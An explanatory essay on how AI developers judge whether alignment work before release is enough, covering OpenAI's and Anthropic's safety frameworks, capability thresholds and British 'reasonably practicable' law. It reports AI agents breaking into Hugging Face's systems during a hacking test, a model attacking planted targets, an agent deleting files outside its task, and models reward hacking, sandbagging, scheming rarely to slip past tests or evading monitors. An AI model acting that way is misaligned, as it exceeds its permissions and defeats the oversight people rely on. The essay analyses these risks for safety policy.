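# Deciding when an AI developer has done enough alignment work before release

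## The release decision and what "enough" could mean

Before an AI company releases a new model, it has to decide whether the model behaves well enough, and whether the company could contain the harm if it does not. Work on either question could continue almost indefinitely, because there is always another test to run or another flaw to train away. At some point the company stops and either releases the model or abandons it. In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). People who work on AI safety disagree about how strict the standard for release should be, and even about what it should measure.

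### From training to release

A large model first learns to predict text. Then, in a phase called reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks while graders, often other models, score the results, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. The company only partly knows what the resulting model can do and how it tends to act, so staff test for both abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and habits, such as lying about unfinished work. Specialists inside and outside the company try to make it misbehave. The company's staff usually also use the model for a while, which is called internal deployment.

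OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, matches safeguards to each stage: sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against both misuse and misalignment once outsiders can use the model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a release needs, the leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result.

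In practice, training may resume after a model is already in use, and release can be provisional too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. It was in limited internal use when staff saw unwanted behaviour that the existing tests had missed. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further, added monitoring and then restored limited access. With Astra, a model earlier than the one it shelved, OpenAI planned to open the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first. A developer therefore usually has to decide who gets a model, with which abilities and under what supervision, as well as whether to release it. Alignment work that is enough for a hundred vetted testers may be far too little for everyone.

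### Alignment work and protection against misuse

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) defines alignment as the work of making AI systems behave as intended and respond to human oversight. Part of that work is training. Researchers improve the reward models, which score a model's behaviour, so that they catch unsafe conduct. They also train models to be honest about what they have done and what they can do, and try to discourage "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high score without achieving what the task was for. The rest of the work is checking whether the training succeeded. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which testers search for bad behaviour.

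Misuse by people is a separate problem. Suppose a model breaks into a hospital's network and the network goes down. A criminal may have told the model to do it, or a technician may have asked it to fix a fault and it broke into a neighbouring system to get a password it needed. The two cases need different remedies even though the damage is the same. A company can refuse the criminal, close the account, or restrict the function to customers it has checked. Those measures don't help with the technician, who asked for nothing wrong, so in that case the company has to change the model or limit what it can reach. A model that faithfully carried out every user's wishes would make the criminal's job easier, which is one reason developers train models to serve users only within bounds.

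OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives separate test results for misuse, where a person wants to do harm, and misaligned action, where a model does harm that nobody asked for. A good score on one is weak evidence about the other. The misuse test used "jailbreaks", which are attempts to talk a model into giving forbidden help, in this case with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The test for misaligned action drew on an incident in which AI agents, while taking a hacking test, compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from that hacking test and planted tempting targets around them. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of the simulated runs, while Astra did so in none.

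Some measures serve both purposes. A monitor that halts a break-in works no matter who started it. But a monitor only limits the damage from a misaligned model without changing the model, and OpenAI writes that such safeguards "cannot replace good alignment". Alignment training is one safeguard among several if "safeguard" means any measure that lowers the chance or size of harm. This makes it harder to decide how much alignment work is enough, since a company with excellent monitoring may argue that it needs less alignment.

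### Risk, and what to subtract from it

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide for writing safety standards, in defining risk by the probability and severity of harm. The most capable models can cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, covers several risks, including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

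Suppose a model without safeguards would have a 1% chance each year of helping attackers cause a disaster that kills 1,000 people, or 10 expected deaths a year. Safeguards lower the chance to 0.2%, or 2 expected deaths a year. This is the residual risk, the risk that remains with all safeguards in place. Suppose also that rivals already sell similar models, and that without this model the same attackers would use a rival's and have a 0.15% chance of success each year, or 1.5 expected deaths. The new model's absolute risk is still 2 expected deaths a year, but its marginal risk, the amount its release adds to what would have happened anyway, is 0.5.

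A company could honestly cite either figure, though one is four times the other. The marginal figure also depends on a guess about what the attackers would otherwise have done and on the choice of baseline. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve companies' policies, includes passages from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI considers how much a model helps a novice make a biological or chemical weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. Both baselines are fixed, so a rival's release of a dangerous model doesn't change them. If the baseline were whatever is on the market, that release would make the next model look safer by comparison.

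Multiplying a disaster's probability by its death toll can hide how large the disaster could be. A 1 in 100,000 chance that a million people die and a 1% chance that a thousand die both come to 10 expected deaths, but many people would not want a company to treat them the same way.

### Three meanings of "enough"

Someone who says that a company has done enough alignment work may mean the effort it spent, the measures it adopted, or the risk that remains. A company can easily do enough by one of these standards but not by another.

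Harrow, a hypothetical company, is about to release an agent that writes software. It has kept sixty researchers on alignment for a year, more than any competitor of its size. Nearly all of them worked on one new training method, which failed. Nobody ran the adversarial audit or built the monitor that Harrow's competitors treat as routine. In internal use, the agent still deletes files outside its assignment about once in 200 sessions. Harrow has done plenty if the test is effort, but it has adopted fewer measures than its competitors, and the remaining risk would alarm any customer whose files the agent could delete.

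If Harrow instead spent three weeks installing every test and monitor that the leading developers use, it would have a complete set of measures for little effort. The agent might still keep deleting files, because the tests cover short tasks and customers will give it long ones. If Harrow sold only a small model that summarises text and cannot touch files, it could do very little work, adopt very few measures, and still leave almost no risk of this kind.

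Of the three, effort is the easiest to document and the poorest evidence. A large budget may show that a company was serious, but a failed project can cost as much as a successful one. An outsider can check measures against a list, but the check is useful only to the extent that the listed measures prevent the harm they are meant to prevent. Remaining risk is what the people exposed to it have reason to care about, but it is the hardest to establish because it requires estimating the probability of an event that may never have happened. Other safety-critical industries attempt this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats safety cases as something to aspire to.

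Company statements tend to mix effort, measures and claims about remaining risk. When OpenAI announced its plans for Astra, it mentioned weeks of delay (effort), described new refusal training and new monitoring (measures), and concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" (a claim about remaining risk). An outsider with access could verify the delay and the monitoring, but the conclusion is a judgment that does not follow from either.

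### What further work costs

Developers need a standard for when to stop alignment work because more of it takes time, staff and computing power. When OpenAI slowed down in the summer of 2026 after the Hugging Face incident, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and held back its largest planned training run for longer. Its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models did. Engineers also took time from other work to review research workloads one at a time and decide which could safely resume. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also describes a shift of resources towards safety. Because these examples include security and monitoring, they overstate what alignment work alone requires, but they give a sense of scale.

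Safeguards make an AI system less useful to customers. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the limits would also block some work by agencies and businesses to repair weaknesses before attackers find them, so in that respect the safeguards also reduce safety.

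Delay also harms users, because they get a model's benefits later. If a model would have helped a laboratory find a treatment, each month of further testing is another month that patients go without it. The developer may also fall behind its rivals. While OpenAI was slowing down, its main competitor, Anthropic, said that its most capable models would need no pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the two companies might end up on different release schedules just as both prepared to sell shares to the public. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI later said that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and argued that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground. Losing ground is bad for the company, but whether it is bad for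 everyone else depends on whether the rival that moves ahead is more or less careful.

These losses are easy to count twice because lost revenue, late benefits and lost ground can all come from the same few weeks of delay. If a customer switches to a rival's model, the developer loses a sale, but the customer still has AI and should not also be counted under benefits forgone.

### Four standards, and the difference between a trigger and a stopping rule

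Four standards have been proposed for weighing all this, and they start from quite different places.

- A capability-threshold policy names levels of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, and attaches stronger safeguards to each. A company may release a model that has crossed a threshold once the safeguards for that level are in place.
- The "reasonably practicable" standard comes from British safety law, where it often goes by the initials ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". A company must go on reducing risk until the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.
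- A state-of-the-art standard compares a company's work with the most advanced safety methods available in the field, which may be well ahead of what most firms do. The company has done enough when it has applied those methods.
- A risk limit puts a ceiling on residual risk. Above the ceiling the company may not release the model, whatever its benefits and however expensive it would be to make it safer.

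To compare these rules, we need to distinguish triggers from stopping rules. A trigger sets when a company must act, and a stopping rule sets when it may stop adding safeguards. Doctors make the same distinction when treating high blood pressure. They start a drug when a patient's pressure reaches one level and stop adding more when it falls to a target. With only the first number, a doctor would not know when the treatment had worked.

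OpenAI's handling of Astra shows a trigger in operation. The top cybersecurity level in its policy, "Critical", includes models that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, so it tightened security and tested its safeguards further without waiting for proof, as a cautious trigger should require. But the ability threshold that triggered the extra testing could not determine how much testing was enough. For that, the *Preparedness Framework* requires that the risks be "sufficiently minimized". The *Frontier Governance Framework* bars deployment when residual risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, but its passage on accepting risk gives no figure for those levels.

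The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy reproduced in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* uses "Capability Thresholds" for the point at which protections need an upgrade and "Required Safeguards" for the standard those protections must meet.

The two kinds of rule also fail differently. A poor trigger makes a company start too late, or spend months guarding against an ability its model does not have. A poor stopping rule can let it stop too early even if it started on time. Better tests of what models can do will improve the trigger but do little for the stopping rule, which depends on evidence about how the model behaves and how well the safeguards hold.

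Reasonable practicability, the state of the art and the risk limit are all stopping rules, which define when a developer has done enough. They can apply before a model becomes dangerous, although each may require very little if the model can do little harm. A capability threshold primarily determines when safeguards are required. It defines "enough" only if the policy also specifies how good those safeguards must be. A word like "sufficiently" needs a definition based on a list of measures, a comparison of costs or a limit on the remaining risk.

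## Capability thresholds that trigger required safeguards

A company that finishes a model before deciding how safe it has to be will decide under commercial pressure, because it has already paid for the training, customers are waiting, and a rival may have just launched a product. The main advantage of a capability threshold is that the company can decide earlier, before anyone knows which product a strict answer would delay. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced policies of this kind in 2023. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the first trial began that September, the month Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy.

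A public threshold also lets others check whether a developer has kept its promise. If a developer promises to have certain defences in place before releasing any model that could help a science graduate make a biological weapon, an employee or a regulator can check whether a model has that ability and whether the defences are in place. A promise to take biological risks seriously is too vague to be proven false.

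Thresholds also place little burden on developers whose models fall well short of all of them, since these developers have to run the tests and do little else. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) reserves the strictest safeguards for the models that pose the greatest risk and gives lower-risk systems more freedom.

Anthropic also found thresholds useful inside the company. Safety work often requires several teams to give up time they would rather spend on products, and a threshold that the next model might cross gives them a deadline. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists this "forcing function" among the policy's past successes.

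### Anthropic's safety levels, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic originally promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risk below acceptable levels. It grouped these measures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). By 2025 each level had a deployment standard, against misuse by customers and staff, and a security standard, against theft of the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief could run them with the safeguards removed. ASL-2 security had to stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 security had to stop attackers other than states, and ASL-3 deployment safeguards had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse.

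Under version 2.2, staff first compared a new model with the last one they had tested fully. The new model needed full tests if it had at least four times the "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the methods, or if six months of other improvements had accumulated. In the full tests, staff had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any threshold. If they couldn't, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed one, install and test the ASL-3 safeguards, and check that the model did not need ASL-4 as well.

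The policy had four thresholds. At CBRN-3 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons, and both ASL-3 standards applied. CBRN-4 concerned help for the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. At AI R&D-4, a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and at AI R&D-5, it could dramatically speed up AI progress.

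Anthropic's 2025 policy tied evidence of alignment to a model's skill at research. The company expected a written case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing misaligned goals only at the two research thresholds. Great skill at hacking would not have triggered this, because Anthropic set no threshold for cyber operations and promised only to keep assessing them.

Anthropic first used the higher level on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standards. It had ruled out that earlier models crossed CBRN-3 but could no longer do so for this one, and its own rule required the higher level even without proof that the model crossed the threshold. The protections included classifiers (separate models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who reported ways to get around the classifiers, and tighter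 security. This is good evidence that thresholds can work, because Anthropic followed a rule it had already published, accepted a real burden when the model only might have crossed the threshold, and had the protections ready on the day of release.

Eight days before the ASL-3 security standard took effect, however, Anthropic narrowed it so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Its reasoning was reasonable. It feared that many people would get access to an unguarded model, and a universal jailbreak, a single trick that defeats all the safeguards, was likelier to cause that than a theft. Few employees could have stolen the weights anyway. But a standard that a company can edit days before it takes effect is fixed in advance only in a loose sense.

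### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability under its Preparedness Framework: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A capability qualifies only if OpenAI can measure it and describe a plausible way it could lead to severe harm, meaning that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and it must be one that nobody could have caused in the same way with the tools available in 2021.

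Each category has two levels. "High" abilities significantly increase an existing danger, and "Critical" abilities create a new kind of danger. In biology, a High model gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, while a Critical one might help an expert invent a threat as bad as the worst known agents. In self-improvement, a High model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. A Critical one could produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months.

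A High model needs safeguards against severe harm before release. A Critical model needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it, because a model that can break into well-defended systems is dangerous inside the company too.

OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that serves as a warning sign, and human experts may then look more closely. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a report that lists how severe harm could occur, matches safeguards to each possibility, and assesses the remaining risk. To address the risk of a misaligned model, OpenAI lets staff argue that the model cannot carry out the harmful task alone, that it applies human values even in unfamiliar situations, that it reliably follows instructions, that overseers would catch it, or that it lacks the necessary access.

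Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses similar thresholds, called "Critical Capability Levels". In the February 2025 version, DeepMind also tried to set a threshold for misalignment itself, with two levels of "instrumental reasoning", roughly a model's ability to work out its own situation and get around oversight. DeepMind proposed automated monitoring at the lower level, but only planned research for the higher level, where a model might evade that monitoring. The September 2025 version added protocols for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and extended safety case reviews beyond releases to large internal deployments.

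### What the Critical level set off at OpenAI

On August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of its cybersecurity threshold. It published the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted access to networks and tools. On August 18, a significant number of these activities were still paused, and safety and alignment research had priority to resume.

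The threshold explains only part of that summer's slowdown. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and immediately halted research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet. An accident caused those pauses, and OpenAI would presumably have ordered them even without a framework.

Both events shaped the new monitoring. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it also required monitoring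 for every other use with tools. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, overstated the overhead as "a fifth of the machine". The 20% applies only to running the monitored models.

On August 28 OpenAI restarted the large training run it had been holding back. On September 1 it confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level, the first model it had placed there. It also judged the safeguards sufficient for release, less than four weeks after its "cannot rule out" assessment.

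The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework required staff to halt further development of a Critical model until OpenAI had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it before the update. OpenAI specified the stricter controls when it already had a valuable model, let work that met them continue, and announced on August 18 that it would revise the framework. This may well satisfy the rule, if the new controls amounted to a Critical standard, but thresholds are supposed to prevent a developer from deciding what the standard requires under those conditions.

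Still, the threshold probably changed what OpenAI did. It had published a description of a dangerous model, and its own test results then came close to matching that description, which would have been awkward to ignore. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing work on its own model over cyber concerns.

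### How Anthropic's numbers and lists gave way to arguments

Anthropic records each revision of its policy in a changelog, so outsiders can see what happened to the original commitments. The 2023 version required staff to spend 1% of computing power on elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do, and to keep a sixfold buffer between the models they tested and the level of danger.

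The buffer was meant to ensure that a model that passed one test could not become dangerous before the next. If staff test a model each time its effective compute grows fourfold, a model that passes while at least a factor of six below the dangerous level cannot reach that level before it is tested again. With a buffer of only three, it could pass that level between tests.

In October 2024 Anthropic dropped both numbers. Staff now had to match the effort they would expect from real adversaries and informally estimate how further research might improve a model's results. Anthropic explained that specific methods went out of date as research progressed, and that the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. That is a fair objection to the number six but a weaker reason to have no number, since not knowing how far away the danger is normally calls for a bigger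 margin.

The same revision replaced tests chosen in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold, because Anthropic's most accurate tests were changing too often for its board to approve them beforehand. The company also turned one of its original triggers, the ability to replicate and adapt without human help, into a checkpoint for further testing. It no longer believed that this ability, at the level it had first considered, called for ASL-3. Keeping the original trigger would have meant spending money on safeguards that the company no longer thought this ability required.

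In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Two months later, version 2.2 of its policy still lacked a full description of ASL-4, though Anthropic planned to add one. It never completed that description, and in February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy. For future levels of ability, it replaced lists of required controls, which it now considered "overly rigid", with descriptions of what a developer should be able to argue about the risk and which attackers the argument should cover.

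The rewrite also removed the pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger, under which Anthropic would stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety, and quotes a board member's objection to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Competition was part of the reason for the change. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated it, argued more broadly that making specific commitments had been a mistake and that aspirational goals would work better. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay on the rewrite, asks whether Anthropic broke promises after benefiting from people's belief in them.

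Version 3.4, from July 2026, has four thresholds. For each one, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly likelier to cause catastrophe |
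| Replacing the scarce experts needed for novel chemical or biological weapons | Apply such protections to a wider range of uses, and share warnings with policymakers | The same kind of argument, covering well-resourced groups |
| Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, with sensitive access and some capacity for subterfuge | Report on the systems' abilities, tendencies and monitoring | A strong argument that the systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely |
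| Automating or dramatically accelerating the research of top teams | Pursue projects in security, record-keeping and alignment testing, and publish reports with outside review | A strong argument covering state-backed users, malicious insiders and models with dangerous goals |

Most of Anthropic's reasons for the revisions are sensible individually, but together the revisions moved many decisions from before a model exists to after, and so lost much of the appeal of thresholds. The changelog shows this, which is a reason to publish such policies even when their commitments don't last.

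### The automated-research threshold

The fourth threshold is the hardest to define. The worry is that AI systems will speed up AI research, producing better systems that speed it up further, until new dangers appear faster than anyone can test for them. Anthropic introduced a threshold for this in 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. In version 3.4, a company can reach the threshold in either of two ways.

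One is replacement, where the models could do the work of all Anthropic's research scientists and engineers for no more than about five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", where Anthropic must observe or expect "double the rate of progress" in AI abilities overall, automation must plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

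Doubling the rate means fitting two ordinary years of progress into one. Suppose that in an ordinary year the computing power used for training triples and the methods become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows 9-fold (3 × 3). A company progressing at double the rate would achieve two such increases in one year, for a total of 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold. Doubling the rate is also much harder than doubling each researcher's output, because twice the research effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

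A threshold based on doubling the rate of progress needs a baseline for comparison. Anthropic changed how it recognises the threshold in April 2026, in a revision that it called mostly clarifying but that included some substantive changes. In July it settled a harder case, in which AI doubles the rate of progress relative to what people would have achieved without it, but observed growth is the same as the year before. This could happen if chip shortages slowed the field so that human researchers alone would manage only 3-fold growth in a year, but with AI's help they reached the usual 9-fold. The rate would have doubled because 9-fold growth equals two successive 3-fold increases.

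Anthropic decided not to count a case where AI doubles the rate of progress but other factors slow the field down. Version 3.4 requires progress to be twice as fast as both the rate expected without much AI assistance and the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has seen without it. Anthropic reasoned that if other factors keep slowing the field, progress may remain steady instead of taking off. Requiring both comparisons makes sense for a threshold meant to catch the start of runaway improvement. It is less useful as a guide to misalignment, because AI systems in the excluded case are already responsible for half the field's progress and have plenty of opportunity to sabotage it. Anthropic has to rely on its separate threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings to cover that danger.

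In an amended share-sale filing dated November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met the automated-research threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The words "observe or expect" allow this, and an early warning is more useful than a late one. But outsiders can't easily check the finding, because they can't test Anthropic's expectations the way they can test whether a model helps a novice make a weapon. Anthropic itself has described the threshold as "difficult to operationalize".

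Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold committed Anthropic to further work, including ambitious research on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic must also keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It must assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by studying their internal workings, and improve its own search for jailbreaks until it outperforms the participants in its programme that rewards people for finding them. At least one outside expert must review its published risk reports.

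Meeting the threshold did not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop training, hold back a release, or satisfy its own recommendations for the industry, which at this threshold include security at roughly level four of a five-level scale devised by the research organisation RAND. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* described the commitment in the rewritten policy as one to pursue the relevant goals in Anthropic's published roadmap, which Anthropic calls public targets rather than "hard commitments". The policy requires Anthropic to delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors. Under the May 2025 policy, dramatic acceleration required at least ASL-4 security, strong enough to stop thieves working for states.

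### When safeguards are due, and how much is enough

One objection to all these policies is that a threshold determines when safeguards are required but not when they are sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that "sufficiently minimizing" a risk would be necessary and sufficient at any level of danger, so a company that promises to do it has committed to almost nothing specific.

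Astra had a 91.5% refusal rate on jailbreaks, backed by other layers of protection. The framework contains no passing mark that would settle whether 85% would have been enough or whether OpenAI should have waited for 99%. Staff must choose a measure of effectiveness and a passing mark for each safeguard, which is better than having an adjective alone as the standard, but they choose the passing marks when they already have a particular model to release.

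A list of required safeguards answers part of this objection. If a policy names classifiers of a certain strength, a reward programme for jailbreaks and specific security controls, the developer has done enough when all of them are in place and pass their tests. A list like this works reasonably well for a danger people already understand, such as a novice asking for help with a known pathogen, and ASL-3 came fairly close to being one. Anthropic is right that a list written years ahead for unfamiliar abilities will probably include the wrong things. But it could still publish a list and revise it, with reasons, when it learned more, as it did with the thresholds.

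Misalignment is a more serious difficulty, because a model's ability to do harm is poor evidence of whether it will do harm unprompted. Astra is a better hacker than Sol, yet in OpenAI's tests it left alone the tempting targets that Sol often went after. A company that ranked the two by hacking ability alone would have expected more trouble from Astra. Developers can also misjudge capability. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told the press that the model that broke into Hugging Face was running without monitoring because the company had underestimated what it could do.

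Defenders of thresholds can reasonably reply that a badly aligned model that cannot hack, deceive its overseers or act alone for long is a nuisance but is unlikely to kill thousands of people. A model's abilities limit the harm it can do, so it is reasonable to assess them first and require evidence of alignment only for models that could do something terrible. This argument depends on measuring ability correctly. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, but the critique of its framework points out that a developer needs an upper bound. The critique recommends adding a safety margin to test results, a practice Anthropic dropped in 2024. OpenAI also recognises that a model might deliberately underperform in tests, and plans in that case to use a cautious upper estimate of its ability.

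Access matters as well as ability, because a company can make an unchanged model far more dangerous by giving it the passwords to its research systems. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems depends partly on how heavily people rely on a system and what it can access. OpenAI's 2025 framework was less consistent. It called for safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of models with High ability in cybersecurity, but only for security controls on models with High ability in self-improvement, even though a model that does the work of a research engineer is well placed to tamper with its successors.

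Once a model has crossed a threshold, the developer needs evidence about its behaviour, and a list of tests is much less helpful for that. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks. Testers who run 10,000 tasks have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, but customers who run 10 million should expect about 100 disasters. A scheming model might deliberately act that rarely. For this reason, according to the critique of OpenAI's framework, it is doubtful that behavioural tests can provide strong evidence against scheming, however many a company adds to its list.

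Another approach is to require developers to argue that their models are safe. For its most demanding threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers show that nobody has trained dangerous goals into their models, deliberately or by accident, or that the models are otherwise unlikely to cause catastrophe on their own. The argument must allow for the possibility that AI systems have tampered with the evidence. In September 2026 OpenAI went further in one respect. It proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, whether or not anyone has noticed that a model has crossed a capability threshold.

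According to 卜's Chinese-language account of the proposal, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documentation must cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. A colleague outside the training team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, to which the team must respond. If staff leave a high-priority alert unanswered past its deadline, training stops automatically. The alert rule is specific enough for an auditor to test, and it applies to a misaligned model of any ability.

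Requiring an argument works better for misalignment than requiring a checklist, because staff must explain why their tests would have caught the problem, not just report that they ran them. But the developer still has to know when the argument is strong enough. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. Its own recommendation uses the word "unlikely", which could mean one chance in a hundred or one in a million.

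## Reducing risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than it saves

A developer that calls a disaster "unlikely" still has to explain why it didn't reduce the risk further. British safety law has a rule for this, which judges worked out in cases about falling rock. The rule applies to one further measure at a time, and a company has done enough when the cost of every measure it left out would be grossly disproportionate to the risk that measure would remove.

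### Two rock falls

Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery in south Wales, was walking along an underground roadway when a mass of rock fell from the side and killed him. According to the *Edwards v National Coal Board* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, the wall was very hard fireclay with no timber or lining to hold it up, and it gave way at a "glassy slant", a slippery layer that does not bind to the rock beside it. Edwards's widow sued the National Coal Board, which ran Britain's nationalised mines.

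The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) explains that this duty was absolute, and that an owner who broke it could escape liability only by proving that avoiding the breach had not been "reasonably practicable". The National Coal Board argued that it could not afford to shore up every roadway in every mine, but in 1949 the Court of Appeal found against it. The Board only had to shore up the roadways that needed it, and it had not shown that the cost of doing so was out of proportion to the danger.

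Lord Justice Asquith's account of "reasonably practicable" became the standard one. He wrote that the phrase is narrower than "physically possible" and that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner may leave the measure out only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". Asquith added that the owner must do this before the accident, so a company cannot wait for a death and then look for reasons why prevention would have been too expensive.

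Five years later the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided a similar case the other way. In *Marshall v Gotham* (1954), a man had been killed in a gypsum mine by a roof fall caused by slickenside, a rare flaw in the rock that the usual checks of the roof did not reveal. Lord Reid said that owners must take a practicable precaution unless it would be unreasonable in all the circumstances, and that a court should not lightly call one unreasonable, since lives may be at stake. He still found for the owners, because the danger was very rare and roof props would have cost a good deal. The props would also have fallen far short of complete protection, and they might have made the miners feel safer than they were.

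Unlike the Coal Board, the owners in *Marshall* could explain why the missing measure was a poor one. The outcome didn't depend on whether anyone had seen the fall coming, because a hidden defect caused each death.

### The phrase in statute

Parliament put "so far as is reasonably practicable" at the centre of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Section 2 requires employers to protect their employees to that extent, and section 3 extends the duty to other people the business puts at risk. Breaching either section is a crime, and here too the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Safety specialists usually say ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), which means much the same.

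The European Commission thought the phrase demanded too little of employers. It took Britain to the European Court of Justice in *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-127/05), arguing that European law made employers responsible for safety without any such qualification. The court dismissed the case in 2007 because the Commission had not shown that the British wording fell short of the relevant directive. The court thus left the test in place, but it did not endorse weighing lives against money.

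Australia's model Work Health and Safety Act, which most states have adopted, spells out what the British Act leaves to the courts. Under section 18, a company has to weigh how likely the harm is, how bad it could be, what the company knows or ought reasonably to know about the hazard and ways to deal with it, and whether those ways are available and suitable. The company may consider cost, including whether it is "grossly disproportionate to the risk", only after assessing the risk and the available measures.

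All these laws apply to ordinary businesses, and nobody wrote them with language models in mind. A developer in San Francisco would have to adopt the test voluntarily or under a new law. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, is already an employer under the 1974 Act, although British courts do not appear to have decided whether section 3 covers a catastrophe caused by a model after its release.

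### How British regulators apply it

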